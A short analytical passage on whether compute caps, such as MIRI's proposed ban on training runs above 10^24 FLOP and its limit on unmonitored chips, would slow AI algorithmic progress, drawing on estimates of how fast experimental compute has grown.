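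A cap may still slow progress in other ways. Forethought argues that some methods are worthwhile only in large runs, so researchers limited to small runs might never notice them or benefit much from them. Discoveries are also taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total compute used in experiments grew by about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

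However, part of that growth probably happened because researchers had more compute, and they may not have needed all of it. MIRI's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would have little effect on a project that could split the same total into a hundred smaller experiments. MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would hinder such a project more, since those chips would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But the limit would work only if officials could find the larger clusters.
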